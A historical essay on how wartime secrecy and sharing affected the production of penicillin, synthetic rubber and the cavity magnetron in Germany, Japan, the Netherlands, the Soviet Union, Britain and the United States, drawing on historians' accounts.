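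Hopes of synthesising penicillin probably caused some delay. When Florey asked the Connaught Laboratories in August 1941 to make penicillin in quantity, its chemists refused, partly because they thought a synthesis was close. They changed their minds two years later, after the African trials. An enemy who had stolen the whole synthesis file before 1945 would not have gained a working production method.

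### Germany

Germany had better access to Allied science than any other outsider. Early in the war it set up an operation to copy British and American articles and distribute them to its scientists. Shama (2009) confirms in *Zones of inhibition* that these articles included work on penicillin. In August 1943 the Berlin pharmacologist Manfred Kiese published a review of penicillin research with 61 references, including Oxford papers from every year from 1940 to 1943.

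German firms had more trouble getting the mould. In June 1942 Hoechst, a division of the chemical combine IG Farben, asked the Dutch national mould collection at Baarn for Fleming's species. The collection had none until September, when it sent a culture to Hoechst and another to IG Farben's Elberfeld division, which had applied separately.

Some researchers believe that the collection's director, Johanna Westerdijk, deliberately sent Germany strains that could not kill bacteria, while others think she had to supply what customers ordered. Lotysz's *When humanitarianism and patriotism collide* leaves the question open. Letters in the Baarn archive suggest that her cultures may simply have been poor producers. In February 1944 a Dutch university laboratory, which Westerdijk had no obvious reason to cheat, reported that her culture gave a very low yield.

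The sulphonamides, which were effective and very profitable, came from Elberfeld. Gerhard Domagk, who had won a Nobel Prize for them, wrote in 1942 that he had taken up moulds to see whether their products could become important rivals to the sulphonamides. He was not trying to produce penicillin in quantity. German groups also duplicated each other's work and squabbled over information, and the government took no interest in industrial production of penicillin until the campaigns of 1943.

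Germany probably first grew penicillin in deep tanks in 1944. According to Omnilogy's *Hitler's Penicillin* (2020), a blog post that cites Shama's research, Hoechst had a team of ten at the end of 1943, still growing mould in shallow jars in what was really a large laboratory, and was using deep fermentation in 1944. Konrad Bernhauer, a chemist and SS member in Prague, also developed a deep process for penicillin during the war, but Bud gives no year for it. Shama's *Pilzkrieg* (2003) notes that the first accounts of the German work were reports by Allied investigators after the surrender. This may be why firm dates are scarce. In June 1944 Hoechst could make only enough penicillin for dusting on surface wounds, and injectable penicillin first appeared that October, in very limited quantities.

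Lack of fermentation skill does not explain this. Bernhauer was a leading authority on growing moulds for industry. An American microbiologist had gone to Prague in 1932 to learn from him, and his textbook was translated into English in the United States in 1942. But he worked in Prague, and the big drug firms were run by people whose successes had come from synthetic chemistry. By the time he chaired the national penicillin committee, it was too late.

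Bombing and a lack of raw materials ended the German effort in late 1944, when Hoechst's laboratory production stopped. That October, industry and universities met near Berlin to discuss penicillin, but they got no government support for making it. The earlier two-year delay between the arrival of the mould and the first small tanks was mostly due to indifference.

### Paris and Delft

Scientists in occupied France could get foreign publications through a smaller version of the German copying service or across the Spanish border. In 1942 H. Penau, of the Roussel laboratories in Paris, brought back a British journal article on penicillin and a culture of the mould from a conference in Madrid. He was publishing on the subject by June 1943. A team at the Pasteur Institute, also in Paris, apparently did not know of his work. The team later recalled learning of the drug's successes from a BBC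 broadcast that autumn, then waiting two more months for publications to arrive across the same border.

With help from the firm Rhône-Poulenc, the Pasteur group made a little impure penicillin. In January 1944 they gave it to a baby with meningitis after sulphonamides had failed. The baby improved and nearly survived.

After the liberation, French military researchers received penicillin moulds from Britain, and the embargo was less of a barrier between them and the Allies. They still could not make the drug in quantity before the war ended, and the first appreciable supplies came from London.

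The Netherlands Yeast and Spirit Factory in Delft did better. It had decades of experience in fermentation, and Kluyver had been its official adviser since 1933. Its staff worked on the mould *Penicillium baculatum* in secret from the Germans, and called the product Bacinol so that the name would not give them away. They got useful information from the BBC's Dutch broadcasts. The Royal Air Force also dropped printed matter over the occupied country, and Shama mentions one drop that included a description of penicillin.

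Shama thinks that information was scarce in the Netherlands, whereas Bio Based Press' *Chemistry vs. bacteria, # 27. Development of penicillin in the Netherlands* (2021) concludes that Kluyver and the factory knew of almost every Allied development. The two accounts probably differ because they refer to different dates. Kluyver's surviving clippings are from 1944. In March of that year a Dutch newspaper, citing a German trade paper, described three ways of growing the mould, including submerged culture. On 12 June the same trade paper reported, by way of Stockholm, Coghill's 5 April speech in Ohio. It named nineteen American producers and explained their methods. A senior scientist's account of a guarded process thus reached an occupied country through the German trade press in about ten weeks.

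Having information was not enough to choose the right mould. In 1944 another Dutch group, led by academics and the drug firm Brocades, announced a mould product they hoped would rival penicillin. Eight teams had worked on it openly, but it was too poisonous to take internally.

Delft's penicillin cured its first well-known patient, Maria Geene, in November 1945, six months after the liberation. By the end of 1946 the Delft factory could supply every Dutch hospital, and in 1949 it began to export. The wartime work gave the factory a start, but large-scale production came only in peacetime, when the Dutch could also catch up on Allied research.

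### Japan

Japan knew the least about penicillin but organised its work on it best. In December 1943 Katsuhiko Inagaki, a 33-year-old army doctor looking for a research topic, borrowed a German medical journal at the Ministry of Education. The journal, which had travelled part of the way by submarine, contained Kiese's review. One of Inagaki's advisers translated the review in two weeks, but on 18 January 1944 the army ministry refused to back the project.

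Nine days later the *Asahi* newspaper printed a report from its correspondent in Buenos Aires. It said that penicillin had saved Winston Churchill from pneumonia, though he had actually taken a sulphonamide. The army approved the research the same day. Kazuo Nitta, who worked on the project as a student, gives more credit to Inagaki, who kept going back to ministries where officials told him that penicillin was an enemy trick. The report and Inagaki's persistence probably both mattered, and the false report seems to have helped more than the accurate scientific review.

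The budget was 150,000 yen, about the price of one fighter plane. Inagaki formed a committee of microbiologists, chemists, doctors and agricultural scientists, which met every month or two and made members share their results. Nitta recalled that Kiese's article was the only information they had. In about six pages, it gave little more than the mould to use, the medium it grew in (Czapek-Dox) and the solvent that would extract the drug (ether).

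The Japanese had to find out everything else themselves. The strains that Nitta's group borrowed from other laboratories were useless, and the published medium gave poor growth, so researchers tried adding other ingredients, including silkworm pupae. By May 1944 they had tested 750 strains, of which five made a broth that still worked when diluted a hundredfold. Work stalled in the rainy season, then advanced quickly in August. By autumn, about nine months after starting, they had purified penicillin. A strain that Tokyo had requested from Germany arrived in October and proved no better than their own.

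Two companies then tried to make penicillin in large quantities. Morinaga, a dairy firm, had a stock of bottles and plenty of milk waste to feed the mould, and the drug maker Banyu had experience with purification. Just before Christmas, each delivered five litres of purified solution. The plan was to make a kilogram a month, enough for 10,000 patients.

American bombers, which had begun attacking Tokyo the previous November, burned down the army medical college and most of Banyu's Tokyo plant in May 1945. Soldiers moved what they could salvage to another factory by rail, and workers there filled 372 vials on the day Japan surrendered. The army had also begun teaching the method to its doctors serving in China, who took cultures back and started small-scale production in their units.

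Japanese factories grew the mould on the surface and never used deep tanks during the war. Burns thinks they were close to succeeding at large-scale production when it ended. That is generous, since they had ten litres of solution in December 1944 and the country was in a poor state by August 1945.

### How much the secrecy mattered

Germany started more than a year before Japan, and its researchers had read everything the Japanese had, since Japan's main source was a German article. Germany also had Bernhauer. Yet by the end of 1944 the two countries had made about equal progress. Priority and organisation can explain this, but secrecy cannot, because it hid the same things from both.

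Canada and Australia took months to start producing penicillin even though the Americans shared their methods openly. Ronald Hare, who ran penicillin production in Toronto, visited Peoria early in 1943, where staff explained the use of corn steep liquor. His plant got its building that September and had top priority for scarce equipment across North America. It produced its first batch on 26 April 1944, and the Canadian government accepted the first vials less than a month later. Australia was quicker. Val Bazeley of the Commonwealth Serum Laboratories toured American firms in September 1943, and Australian army doctors were testing his penicillin the following March.

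So a well-equipped country with full access took between six months and a little over a year. Japan, without access, took about nine months to get a pure sample, and it then needed the strains, the corn steep liquor and the factories. In 1946 an American adviser brought corn steep liquor and strains, including one for submerged culture, and output rose quickly. Japan was also at peace by then, so the comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the know-how. Still, the embargo probably delayed large-scale production in Japan. It made much less difference in Germany, where nobody in power wanted the drug badly enough until 1944.

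Britain's difficulty in producing penicillin is hard to blame on secrecy. It had the inventors, the papers and an ally willing to share, but the first British company to make penicillin for Oxford, Kemball Bishop, had no experience of deep fermentation and grew the mould in trays. British industry was still paying for deep fermentation long after the embargo had ended. Glaxo alone paid Merck half a million pounds in the decade to 1956, about 3 percent of its net profits. The money was for unpatented know-how in running the tanks, though the British public suspected it was for patent royalties on a British discovery, and Merck looked into the matter.

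## Synthetic rubber: methods shared, withheld and traded

When the United States entered the war, the German chemical combine IG Farben knew more than any American company about making synthetic rubber for tyres. It had been a partner of Standard Oil of New Jersey throughout the 1930s, so American industry already had part of the German method. How much of it the Americans had is still disputed, because almost everyone who gave evidence had a reason to slant their account.

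The method for making synthetic rubber mattered because the United States used 53 percent of the world's natural rubber in 1939 and had no plan to make a substitute. Its supply came mostly from plantations in Southeast Asia, which Japan invaded after Pearl Harbor.

### From butadiene to tyres

Natural rubber consists of long, tangled chains of a small molecule, isoprene. The rubber tree links these molecules beneath its bark, a process called polymerization. The material stretches because the chains coil. Manufacturers heat it with sulphur, which ties neighbouring chains together so that a tyre keeps its shape when it gets hot.

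Buna S, which IG Farben developed in 1929, is a synthetic rubber made of about 70 percent butadiene and 30 percent styrene. The Americans made it under the name GR-S, for Government Rubber-Styrene.

A producer first needs butadiene, a gas. German plants made it from acetylene, which they got from coal and lime. The Russian chemist Lebedev had found a cheap way to make butadiene, and Soviet plants used grain as the raw material. American firms could make it from refinery gases or grain alcohol. The alcohol route cost almost four times as much, but existing plants could start on it sooner.

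The next step is emulsion polymerization. Operators stir butadiene and styrene into soapy water in a closed vessel, which breaks them into tiny droplets, and add a catalyst to start them linking into chains. The water carries off heat and keeps the mixture thin enough to stir. Wartime American plants ran the reaction for 12 hours at 50°C. A small dose of another chemical keeps the chains from growing too long, and operators stop the reaction before all the raw material is used up, because the chains would otherwise link into a tough gel. They then recover the unused butadiene and styrene, curdle the milky liquid with salt and acid, and wash and dry the rubber crumbs.

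Buna S was so hard that tyre makers could not work it on their ordinary machines. Nobody had solved this problem when IG Farben signed its first production contract with the German government in 1937. The firm later found that heating the rubber broke it down enough to process.

An outsider could learn the ingredients and their proportions fairly easily. It was harder to learn how to add the catalyst, control the reaction in a large vessel, and mix and mould the rubber afterwards. According to the economic historian Jochen Streb, in *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change*, the wartime American improvements to the recipe and to polymerization depended on particular employees, and other companies could not repeat them without those employees' practical instruction.

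### IG Farben and Standard Oil

Standard Oil went to IG Farben for fuel technology, not rubber. In the mid-1920s it feared that American oil wells would run dry, and IG Farben had a process for turning coal into liquid fuel that also promised to get more petrol out of crude oil. In November 1929 the two companies agreed to divide the markets outside Germany, with Standard taking oil and IG Farben chemicals. A year later they founded a joint company, Jasco, in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to turn each other's inventions into products. Streb (2004), in *Der transatlantische Wissenstransfer auf dem Gebiet der Synthesekautschukforschung in Krieg und Frieden*, a history of this exchange, notes that both companies sent scientists and engineers to work there for a time, because some of the knowledge could be transferred only by sending the people who had it.

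Each partner tried to learn as much and tell as little as it could. In April 1932 IG Farben showed Standard a plastic made from isobutylene, a by-product of oil refining, and said that it had failed to turn it into a usable rubber. This disclosure led Standard to investigate isobutylene, and in 1937 two Standard chemists found that adding a little butadiene produced a usable rubber. Standard at first hid the discovery from IG Farben, in breach of their agreement, so that it would get the credit. The new rubber, butyl, became America's second most important synthetic rubber of the war.

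Hardly anyone in America wanted to make Buna S, because natural rubber was too cheap. A British scheme to restrict exports had pushed its price to 72.5 cents a pound in the 1920s, which led IG Farben to resume rubber research in 1926. By 1932 the price had fallen to 3.4 cents. IG Farben was also reluctant to build a factory, but it gave in to pressure from the Nazi government, which wanted Germany to do without imports and guaranteed the price and the sales.

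By 1938 the American tyre companies were getting interested in synthetic rubber, and Goodyear was running its own polymerization experiments. Fritz ter Meer, the IG Farben director in charge of the talks, discussed this with German officials that March. He recorded in his *File Note of Defendant ter Meer* (1938) that conferences with Standard, Goodrich and Goodyear had so far been meant only to reassure the Americans and perhaps to keep the companies from starting their own work. He doubted that this could continue for long without endangering IG Farben's rights. In October the Ministry of Economics let the firm use its patented processes and know-how abroad, but required it to ask before passing on any fundamental new knowledge.

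IG Farben then became much more open. Its lawyers later told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that in late 1938 it offered Standard a version of the process that started from oil, and demonstrated it to Standard's engineers at an experimental plant in Oppau. In 1939 one of its leading experts toured the American tyre industry to explain how to make tyres with Buna. When war began that September, the partners met in the Netherlands and split their patents by territory. Standard got the Buna rights for the United States, France and the British Empire, and IG Farben kept the rest of the world. Standard again asked for current information on the production process, and IG Farben refused, citing a government ban. Streb and the American economist Robert Solo, whose *Synthetic Rubber* (1959) is a study for a Senate subcommittee on patents, both describe the split and the refusal.

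Standard now had the legal right to make Buna S, the recipe and some experience of the rubber in tyres, but it lacked up-to-date working details of a German factory. Solo adds that in 1940 IG Farben refused to describe its polymerization units while Standard was disclosing everything about its butyl research.

### The denials and the testimony

In March 1942 the US Justice Department accused Standard of holding back American Buna because Hitler's government wanted it to. The company paid a $50,000 fine and released its Buna patents for general use. It argued that America had got the better of the bargain, and Robert Haslam, one of its vice-presidents, made that case in the *Petroleum Times*.

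Haslam's article became known in Germany in the spring of 1944, when American bombers were destroying German cities. It suggested that IG Farben's technology had helped them. In a memorandum dated 6 June, the firm stated that on Buna "we never gave technical information to the Americans". It said they had received only the share of the patents that the contracts gave them, and that in wartime a state would ignore enemy patents anyway. The firm also listed what the Germans had gained, including the production plans and know-how for tetraethyl lead, which the Americans had given them shortly before the war. It claimed that modern warfare would be impossible without this petrol additive.

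After the war the Americans tried 23 IG Farben officials. One of them, August von Knieriem, had circulated the memorandum. He told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that the firm had written it in case somebody accused its directors of treason. He conceded that it was possibly "a little exaggerated in view of its purpose", though he was no technical expert.

In January 1942 ter Meer assured Carl Krauch, the chairman of IG Farben's supervisory board, who also oversaw chemical production for the government, that nobody had given practical knowledge of Buna production to foreigners. He later testified before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that this was untrue. "We had given Standard Oil informally a good deal of information," he said, and he agreed with his lawyer that the Americans had received know-how through experiments in Baton Rouge, inspections at Oppau, reports, drawings, samples and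 tyre tests. He had lied, he explained, because an investigation could have endangered him and the colleagues who had passed on the information after consulting him.

His confession is more believable than the denial, but it was also convenient. The prosecution was arguing that IG Farben had used its contracts to weaken Germany's future enemies, and a firm that had taught the Americans to make tyres was harder to convict of that. Two Standard Oil officials supported ter Meer, but Standard had its own reasons for telling the same story, as it had since 1942. The judges of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal accepted his account and found that the record did not show IG Farben had withheld any information. A separate opinion, probably by Judge Hebert, concluded instead that the firm had worked with the Nazi government to mislead Standard. The tribunal acquitted all the defendants of planning aggressive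 war but convicted ter Meer of plunder and of using slave labour, according to the introduction to the trial volumes on Legal Tools.

Streb thinks an objective judgement is difficult because so many of the documents are self-serving. He is probably right when it comes to how much was shared, but much of the conflict between accounts disappears once the dates and kinds of knowledge are separated. Knowledge of the product and of tyre making crossed the Atlantic freely in 1938 and 1939, partly by word of mouth and in visits that would have left few papers. Factory know-how became harder to get after the war began, and ter Meer himself testified that IG Farben passed on nothing about Buna from then on.

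The Americans then built the factories without the missing know-how. They had tyre companies with research departments, their own polymerization experiments and, after Pearl Harbor, almost unlimited public money, so their success does not mean that the know-how was worthless.

### The American pool

The American government financed 15 Buna S plants, 17 butadiene plants and 5 styrene plants. It leased the Buna S plants to tyre and rubber companies for a dollar a year each, and a public body, the Rubber Reserve Company, paid their costs. The companies were competitors, so the government had to get them to share what they knew.

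Each participating company let Rubber Reserve use its Buna patents, and Rubber Reserve licensed them free to everyone else in the programme. In 1943 Standard added its Buna S patents for their full term. The largest tyre companies and Standard formed a committee to exchange technical information. Among butadiene and styrene producers, a technical adviser instead held the information and decided what to pass on.

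Streb's figures, in metric tonnes of Buna S, show how quickly the programme grew.

| Year | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 20,576 | – |
| 1940 | 37,137 | – |
| 1941 | 65,889 | 231 |
| 1942 | 94,166 | 3,781 |
| 1943 | 110,569 | 185,175 |
| 1944 | 97,493 | 680,992 |
| 1945 | – | 730,914 |

Even so, American output for 1943, the year planners had expected to be the most dangerous for rubber supplies, was only about 40 percent of what a presidential committee had asked for. Solo blames poor planning and shortages of equipment, raw materials and labour more than a lack of methods. Butadiene could be made from refinery gases, but the air forces wanted those gases for aviation fuel.

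But some of the delay came from unfamiliar processes. Plants using alcohol started with few problems, ran at up to 213 percent of their rated capacity, and supplied more than four fifths of the butadiene in 1943. A Phillips Petroleum plant built to use natural butane never got above 60 percent of its capacity in 1944 because of trouble with the process. Solo concluded that planners should heavily discount experts' forecasts for complicated new processes. Jesse Jones, the official who controlled the money, told the committee that before his staff learned otherwise, "I thought that all you could do with alcohol was to drink it," so he could not have weighed the forecasts himself.

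In Solo's judgement, the sharing worked well enough among a few big companies but badly beyond them. A butadiene producer had to know that another firm had a particular piece of data before it could ask for it, and it had to justify each request. The firm that needed a figure therefore had to guess who had it, whereas in the uranium work Pegram had to guess who might need Fermi's carbon figure. The single technical adviser also arbitrated the patent disputes, directed a research institute in Pittsburgh part-time and served as Rubber Reserve's entire technical staff.

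The royalties also discouraged producers from adopting each other's methods. Rubber Reserve paid a butadiene producer an eighth of a cent per pound to cover the use of everyone's inventions, which came to $125,000 on 100 million pounds. The producer could keep all of it if it used only its own methods, but might have to hand over a share if it adopted a rival's better one. Because Rubber Reserve already covered the producer's costs, the producer gained nothing from the savings a better method would bring.

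That argument rests on the wording of contracts and leaves out other motives. Contemporaries described fierce competition among the Buna S plants to produce the most. Some historians attribute this to patriotism, but Streb suspects that managers and workers also feared for their jobs, since the government might close the weaker plants once natural rubber was available again. A plant at risk of closure had strong reasons both to adopt its rivals' improvements and to withhold its own.

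### Costs and new rubbers

In the German programme, IG Farben made the same rubber without having to share its methods with domestic competitors. Streb compared the two programmes to study how each government's contracts affected the firms.

American plants worked on cost-plus contracts, under which the government covered whatever they spent. IG Farben's first contract was similar but added a bonus of a tenth of any savings. Later the company sold its rubber to tyre makers at prices that a government commissioner fixed and periodically cut, so it could keep whatever it saved until the next cut. At its main plant, Schkopau, production costs fell by 36 percent between 1939 and early 1944.

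American costs appear to have improved much more, falling from 35.5 cents a pound in 1943 to 13.6 cents in 1948. Most of that drop came from replacing expensive butadiene made from alcohol with cheap butadiene made from oil. Streb recalculated the costs as if the Americans had used oil from the beginning, and found that they would have fallen only from 14.2 cents to 13.6. He concludes that the German firm, which profited from cost savings, looked harder for them.

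Scale could explain some of the German improvement. Two thirds of it came in the first year, when Schkopau raised its output by nearly three quarters. But the average American plant almost quadrupled its output between 1943 and 1944, and its costs, as adjusted by Streb, did not fall. German industry's use of concentration camp prisoners and other forced labourers raises a larger doubt, because Streb leaves open how far this lowered its costs. IG Farben was building its fourth Buna works at Auschwitz.

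His other finding, which bears more directly on the pool, is that American research did little beyond improving Buna S while IG Farben's laboratories worked out the basis of several better products. By combining two chemicals to start the reaction, they could make "cold" rubber in 12 hours at 10°C, or in under an hour at 40°C, which saved energy and raised output. They learned to stretch the supply by adding mineral oil to the rubber. They also expected truck and aircraft tyres to need a synthetic with the same molecular structure as natural rubber.

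American investigators questioned the Germans after the war and took these ideas home. Carl Marvel, an Illinois chemist and one of the investigators, wrote in 1956 that a very large proportion of the government's synthetic rubber research had started from their reports. American companies soon turned all three ideas into products, so Streb thinks they had been capable of finding them themselves.

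Streb blames the pool, under which a company could neither patent a new rubber for its own exclusive use nor keep the know-how secret, and so had nothing to gain by inventing one during the war. Firms made small improvements and spent government research money on equipping laboratories for later competition. Solo had made a similar complaint more than forty years earlier about contracts that paid for research effort regardless of results. Exclusive patent rights returned in 1955, and Streb reports that the companies then revealed what they had been holding back.

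I.G. Farben's head start is another plausible explanation, though. The company had been studying synthetic rubber since 1926, while the Americans had to build an industry from almost nothing in two years. Engineers trying to get a butadiene plant to run had little time to work on the kinds of rubber that came in the 1950s. The pool probably weakened the incentive to invent, but a comparison of two countries cannot show by how much.

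The secrecy orders that Gross studied also held back later inventions, but they did so by hiding ideas that inventors could have built on. The rubber companies could see each other's ideas but had less reason to produce new ones. A government that makes rival firms share their methods in an emergency may get the product sooner but end up with less research later.

### Trading with the Soviet Union

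The Soviet Union had been making synthetic rubber for years and was especially good at making butadiene from alcohol. The Germans wanted this knowledge too. After they invaded, IG Farben negotiated over a company to run captured rubber plants. According to a document at the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, it was still undecided in June 1942 how far IG Farben could go in using, inside Germany, the manufacturing methods it found in Soviet Russia.

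In 1942 the Soviet Union offered to exchange information with the United States, and the presidential committee on rubber criticised American officials for not taking up the offer. The new Rubber Director therefore sent a mission under Ernest Pittman, the president of a chemical company. Its members spent two months gathering the latest American data and flew to Russia that December with authority to trade it. Richard's State Department memorandum, which describes the Americans' general rules for sharing with allies, includes an attached account of what followed.

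The two sides spent several weeks in Moscow exchanging generalities. The Soviets then took the Americans round three rubber plants, but gave them no details of the equipment, the production methods, or how operators introduced the catalyst or controlled polymerization. Staff at the plants said that such information was available only in Moscow. On 20 February 1943, officials in Moscow refused to give it and said that a Soviet mission to the United States might disclose it instead. That mission had landed four days earlier, and no one had told Pittman it was leaving. He withdrew his offer, and his party got home only after the American ambassador intervened.

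The plant visit had evidently not been enough. Pittman's chemists made one supervised tour, and they could not see the important variables of the process, such as the timing of the catalyst, from the factory floor. Soviet inspectors had learned more from American war plants, but they had fairly free access and equipment on order.

The Soviet mission in Washington asked for much more than data. On 22 March it refused to begin until the Americans agreed to supply equipment for plants making butadiene, styrene, Buna S, neoprene, alcohol and butyl, and technical help in designing, installing and starting them up. The drafters of that list apparently expected drawings alone to be of limited use. Bradley Dewey, the deputy Rubber Director, answered that equipment was outside his authority and that the neoprene and alcohol processes belonged to Du Pont and Standard.

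The Soviet side returned in July and accepted Pittman's original terms, but by then many of the new American plants were running, and their engineers had answered most of the questions they had wanted to ask in Moscow. The Soviets could now offer mainly refinements in quality, cost and yield, some of which would have required changes to equipment and slowed production. Dewey declined and gave the visitors a courtesy tour of some factories.

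Richard thought that the bargaining had delayed America by months when its war production was at risk. His is the only account used here, and he admitted that the delays were not all the Soviets' fault. The loss also looks smaller in light of Solo's production figures. The American alcohol plants, which would have gained most from Soviet advice, had little trouble. Shortages of equipment and refinery gas, which Soviet advice could not have fixed, were mostly what held back output in 1943.

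Still, the Soviet method had a high yield, and the Americans remained interested in it. A new Soviet negotiator, Dr Petrenko, arrived in March 1944. On 29 June he told Dewey that he was ready to exchange information on everything except the production of butadiene from alcohol, because he was waiting for instructions from Moscow on that subject.

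## Radar: captured sets, spies and mass production

The rubber talks with Moscow dragged on for eighteen months, partly because neither government wanted to share its secrets first. In 1940 Britain had shared first with the United States, handing over its most important radar device, the cavity magnetron, along with the drawings, because British factories could not make nearly enough magnetrons. The Germans later found one in a crashed bomber, and American engineers spying for Moscow copied the plans of radars that used it.

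### What a magnetron does

Radar finds a ship or an aircraft by sending out pulses of radio waves and timing the echoes. When the war began, Britain had a chain of coastal stations that could detect a high-flying aircraft about 150 miles away, using wavelengths of 10 to 13 metres. Experimental sets for aircraft used 1.5 metres, which was still too long. A radio beam spreads by an angle that depends on the wavelength and the size of the aerial:

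beam width in radians ≈ wavelength ÷ aerial width

An aerial one metre across gives a beam about 6 degrees wide at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, and hardly a beam at all at 1.5 metres. A night fighter using the longer wavelength sent much of each pulse into the ground, and beyond a certain range the ground's echo hid the enemy aircraft. The tubes of the time lost power quickly at wavelengths below 1.5 metres. *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* (Redhead, 2001) describes how Mark Oliphant, a physics professor at Birmingham, pressed for a tube that would give about a kilowatt at 10 centimetres.

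The cavity magnetron is a copper block with a central hole surrounded by a ring of smaller holes, the cavities, each joined to the central hole by a narrow slot. A heated rod, the cathode, runs down the centre and gives off electrons. A high voltage pulls them towards the copper, and a magnet bends their paths so that they circle past the slots. Their motion starts currents oscillating in the cavities, much as air blown across the opening of a whistle starts a note. A loop of wire inside one cavity draws off the energy as radio waves. The size of the cavities sets the frequency, and the solid copper carries away the heat that had limited earlier tubes.

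John Randall and Henry Boot, two physicists in Oliphant's laboratory, settled the basic design in one afternoon in November 1939. On 21 February 1940 their first tube produced 400 watts at a wavelength of 9.8 centimetres. It was a laboratory device, with sealing wax in the joints and a pump that had to run all the time.

Eric Megaw's team at the General Electric Company (GEC), a British firm in Wembley, made the magnetron suitable for factory production. They shortened the tube to fit between the poles of a permanent magnet and replaced the wax with gold seals. *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985) recounts that they used the chamber of a Colt revolver as a drilling guide. On 8 May 1940, two days before Germany attacked in the west, M. Ponte of a Paris radio company brought Megaw a French magnetron with a large oxide-coated cathode. Such a cathode could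 supply very large currents, but tube designers had thought that electrons falling back onto the coating would destroy it. The French tube showed that they didn't. By 1 July a GEC tube with an oxide-coated cathode was producing 5-kilowatt pulses.

Making thousands of these tubes alike was a separate problem, because any error in machining the cavities changes the frequency. If every dimension of a block is one percent too large, the frequency falls by about one percent, which is 30 megahertz at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. *Velocity Modulated Tubes*, an online museum's catalogue, lists frequency grades of the NT98, an early British naval magnetron, including one of 2,980 to 3,005 megahertz and another of 2,940 to 2,980. The makers probably sorted finished tubes into grades because they could not hit a chosen frequency every time.

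Copper is also awkward to machine, and the blocks needed several machining operations to tight tolerances, according to Marconi Radar History, a site about one of the three main British suppliers. Factories also could not keep making the same design for years. A museum record at Ingenium, in Canada, notes that each new radar generally needed its own new magnetron, whereas an ordinary vacuum tube could serve many purposes. By the end of 1941, GEC and British Thomson-Houston had made about 2,000 magnetrons between them.

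### A secret that others had already found

The British guarded the magnetron closely. Marconi's workers stamped a serial number on every copper block and had to account even for the scrap. But engineers in several other countries had already come up with the same idea, and some had published it.

Arthur Samuel of Bell Telephone Laboratories in the United States applied for a patent on a four-cavity magnetron in 1934 and received it in 1936. Hans Hollmann patented a multi-cavity design in Berlin in 1935, but the German military disliked its frequency drift. In 1937 Albert Wood suggested to the British navy a metal block with six or eight small holes, and the navy replied that its tube department was too busy.

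Two Soviet engineers, N.F. Alekseev and D.D. Malairov, went further in 1936 and 1937 by building water-cooled copper blocks with cavities drilled in them. A four-cavity version gave about 300 watts at 10 centimetres. They published the design in a Soviet physics journal in 1940, and an American engineering journal printed the paper in English in 1944, during the war. Redhead thinks Randall and Boot almost certainly did not know of this work or of the other early designs.

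By 1939 the Japan Radio Company, working with the Japanese navy, had an eight-cavity magnetron that produced 500 watts at 10 centimetres, more than Randall and Boot's first tube produced at Birmingham the following year. Redhead credits Randall and Boot with the design that made high power possible, in which the copper block itself formed the wall of the vacuum tube. Earlier designers had mostly put the block inside a glass bulb or a pumped chamber. Using the block as the wall let the magnet sit closer and made cooling easier. In 1941 the Japanese company also built a prototype of this kind, which closely resembled the first British production tubes.

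Neither the Soviet Union nor Japan went from a working sample to a large supply. The Soviet tube needed a continuously running pump, and its designers did not report trying short pulses, which most radars needed. It does not seem to have been used in any Soviet radar. Japan lacked the material for permanent magnets and the factories to make the 1941 tube in quantity. Brittain adds that Japan's army and navy cooperated badly and that it had no central radar laboratory. British secrecy can explain little of this, since both countries had worked out the principle independently of Britain.

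### The gift to America

Early in 1940 Sir Henry Tizard, the Air Ministry's chief scientific adviser, proposed that Britain share its military science with the United States and Canada in return for help with technology and production. Some officials feared that the magnetron would reach German intelligence through the Americans. The argument went on through the fall of France until Churchill gave final approval on 9 August. The mission packed GEC's magnetron number 12 into a black metal deed box with manuals, circuit diagrams, blueprints and films.

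Its members first looked at what the Americans had. American naval officers complained that their microwave tubes, called klystrons, produced only about 10 watts. On 19 September, in the Washington apartment of Alfred Loomis, who chaired the government's microwave committee, the British brought out a tube that produced a thousand times as much. Ten days later they showed Loomis's colleagues the drawings and construction details. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Loomis thought the disclosure put America two years ahead of where it had been. This was Loomis's first impression, but he had just spent months surveying the American work.

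Bell's tube experts, including Samuel, who had patented a cavity magnetron six years earlier, met the British on 3 October to plan a test. On 6 October they switched on the British tube, which nobody had run since it left Wembley two months before, and it produced 10 to 15 kilowatts.

The next day Bell's director telephoned the mission, agitated. His staff had X-rayed the tube and counted eight cavities, while the drawings showed six, and they suspected a trick. The British could not explain the difference until they telephoned Megaw. After some thought he remembered that GEC had made the first ten tubes with six cavities, the eleventh with seven, which did not work, and the twelfth with eight. In the rush he had forgotten to have the drawings changed. The Americans copied the tube rather than the drawings.

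An enemy who had stolen only the drawings could still have built a working magnetron, because the six-cavity tubes worked well, but he would have missed the later design, which suited the standard magnet better. The Americans found the discrepancy because they had both the tube and the drawings, and they resolved it in a day because they could telephone the man who had made the tube.

By mid-November Bell had made several copies, and by 2 December it had delivered five to the new Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The mission left the original in Canada, where engineers X-rayed it again. The Northern Electric Company in Montreal delivered satisfactory tubes early in February 1941, although nobody in Canada had known of 10-centimetre magnetrons until September. A good tube maker could evidently copy a sample in two to five months with the designers' help.

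The help continued after the 1940 sample. A magnetron can oscillate in several patterns at nearly the same frequency, and early ones jumped between them. In September 1941 James Sayers and colleagues at Birmingham connected alternate segments of the copper with short pieces of metal, which moved the patterns' frequencies further apart. This change, called strapping, raised efficiency from 12 to 55 percent under the same test conditions. Oliphant, who was in the United States, told the Americans and Canadians, and they strapped every magnetron they were making. A country with only the 1940 sample would have had to discover strapping for itself.

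### Mass production at Raytheon

Raytheon, a Massachusetts company that had lost money in 10 of its first 19 years, was among the firms that received the British design. Its leading tube engineer, Percy Spencer, had only a grade-school education and had taught himself from textbooks while standing watch in the navy. According to Invention & Technology's *The Greatest Discovery Since Fire*, one of his engineers collected all the new vacuum-tube patents every week and wrote a paragraph on how each might apply to Raytheon's products.

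The British machined each cavity out of solid copper, so the quality of every block depended on the machinist's care. Spencer had thin slices of the block stamped out of copper sheet, each with the whole pattern of holes and slots. Workers stacked the slices in a frame to the required thickness. The American Physical Society describes how the stack then went through an oven on a conveyor belt, where silver solder fused it into one piece. Once a toolmaker had made an accurate die, every slice came out the same. Spencer also replaced the soldered wires inside the tube with a solid ring.

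Workers ran the finished tubes continuously on racks to improve their vacuum and reliability.

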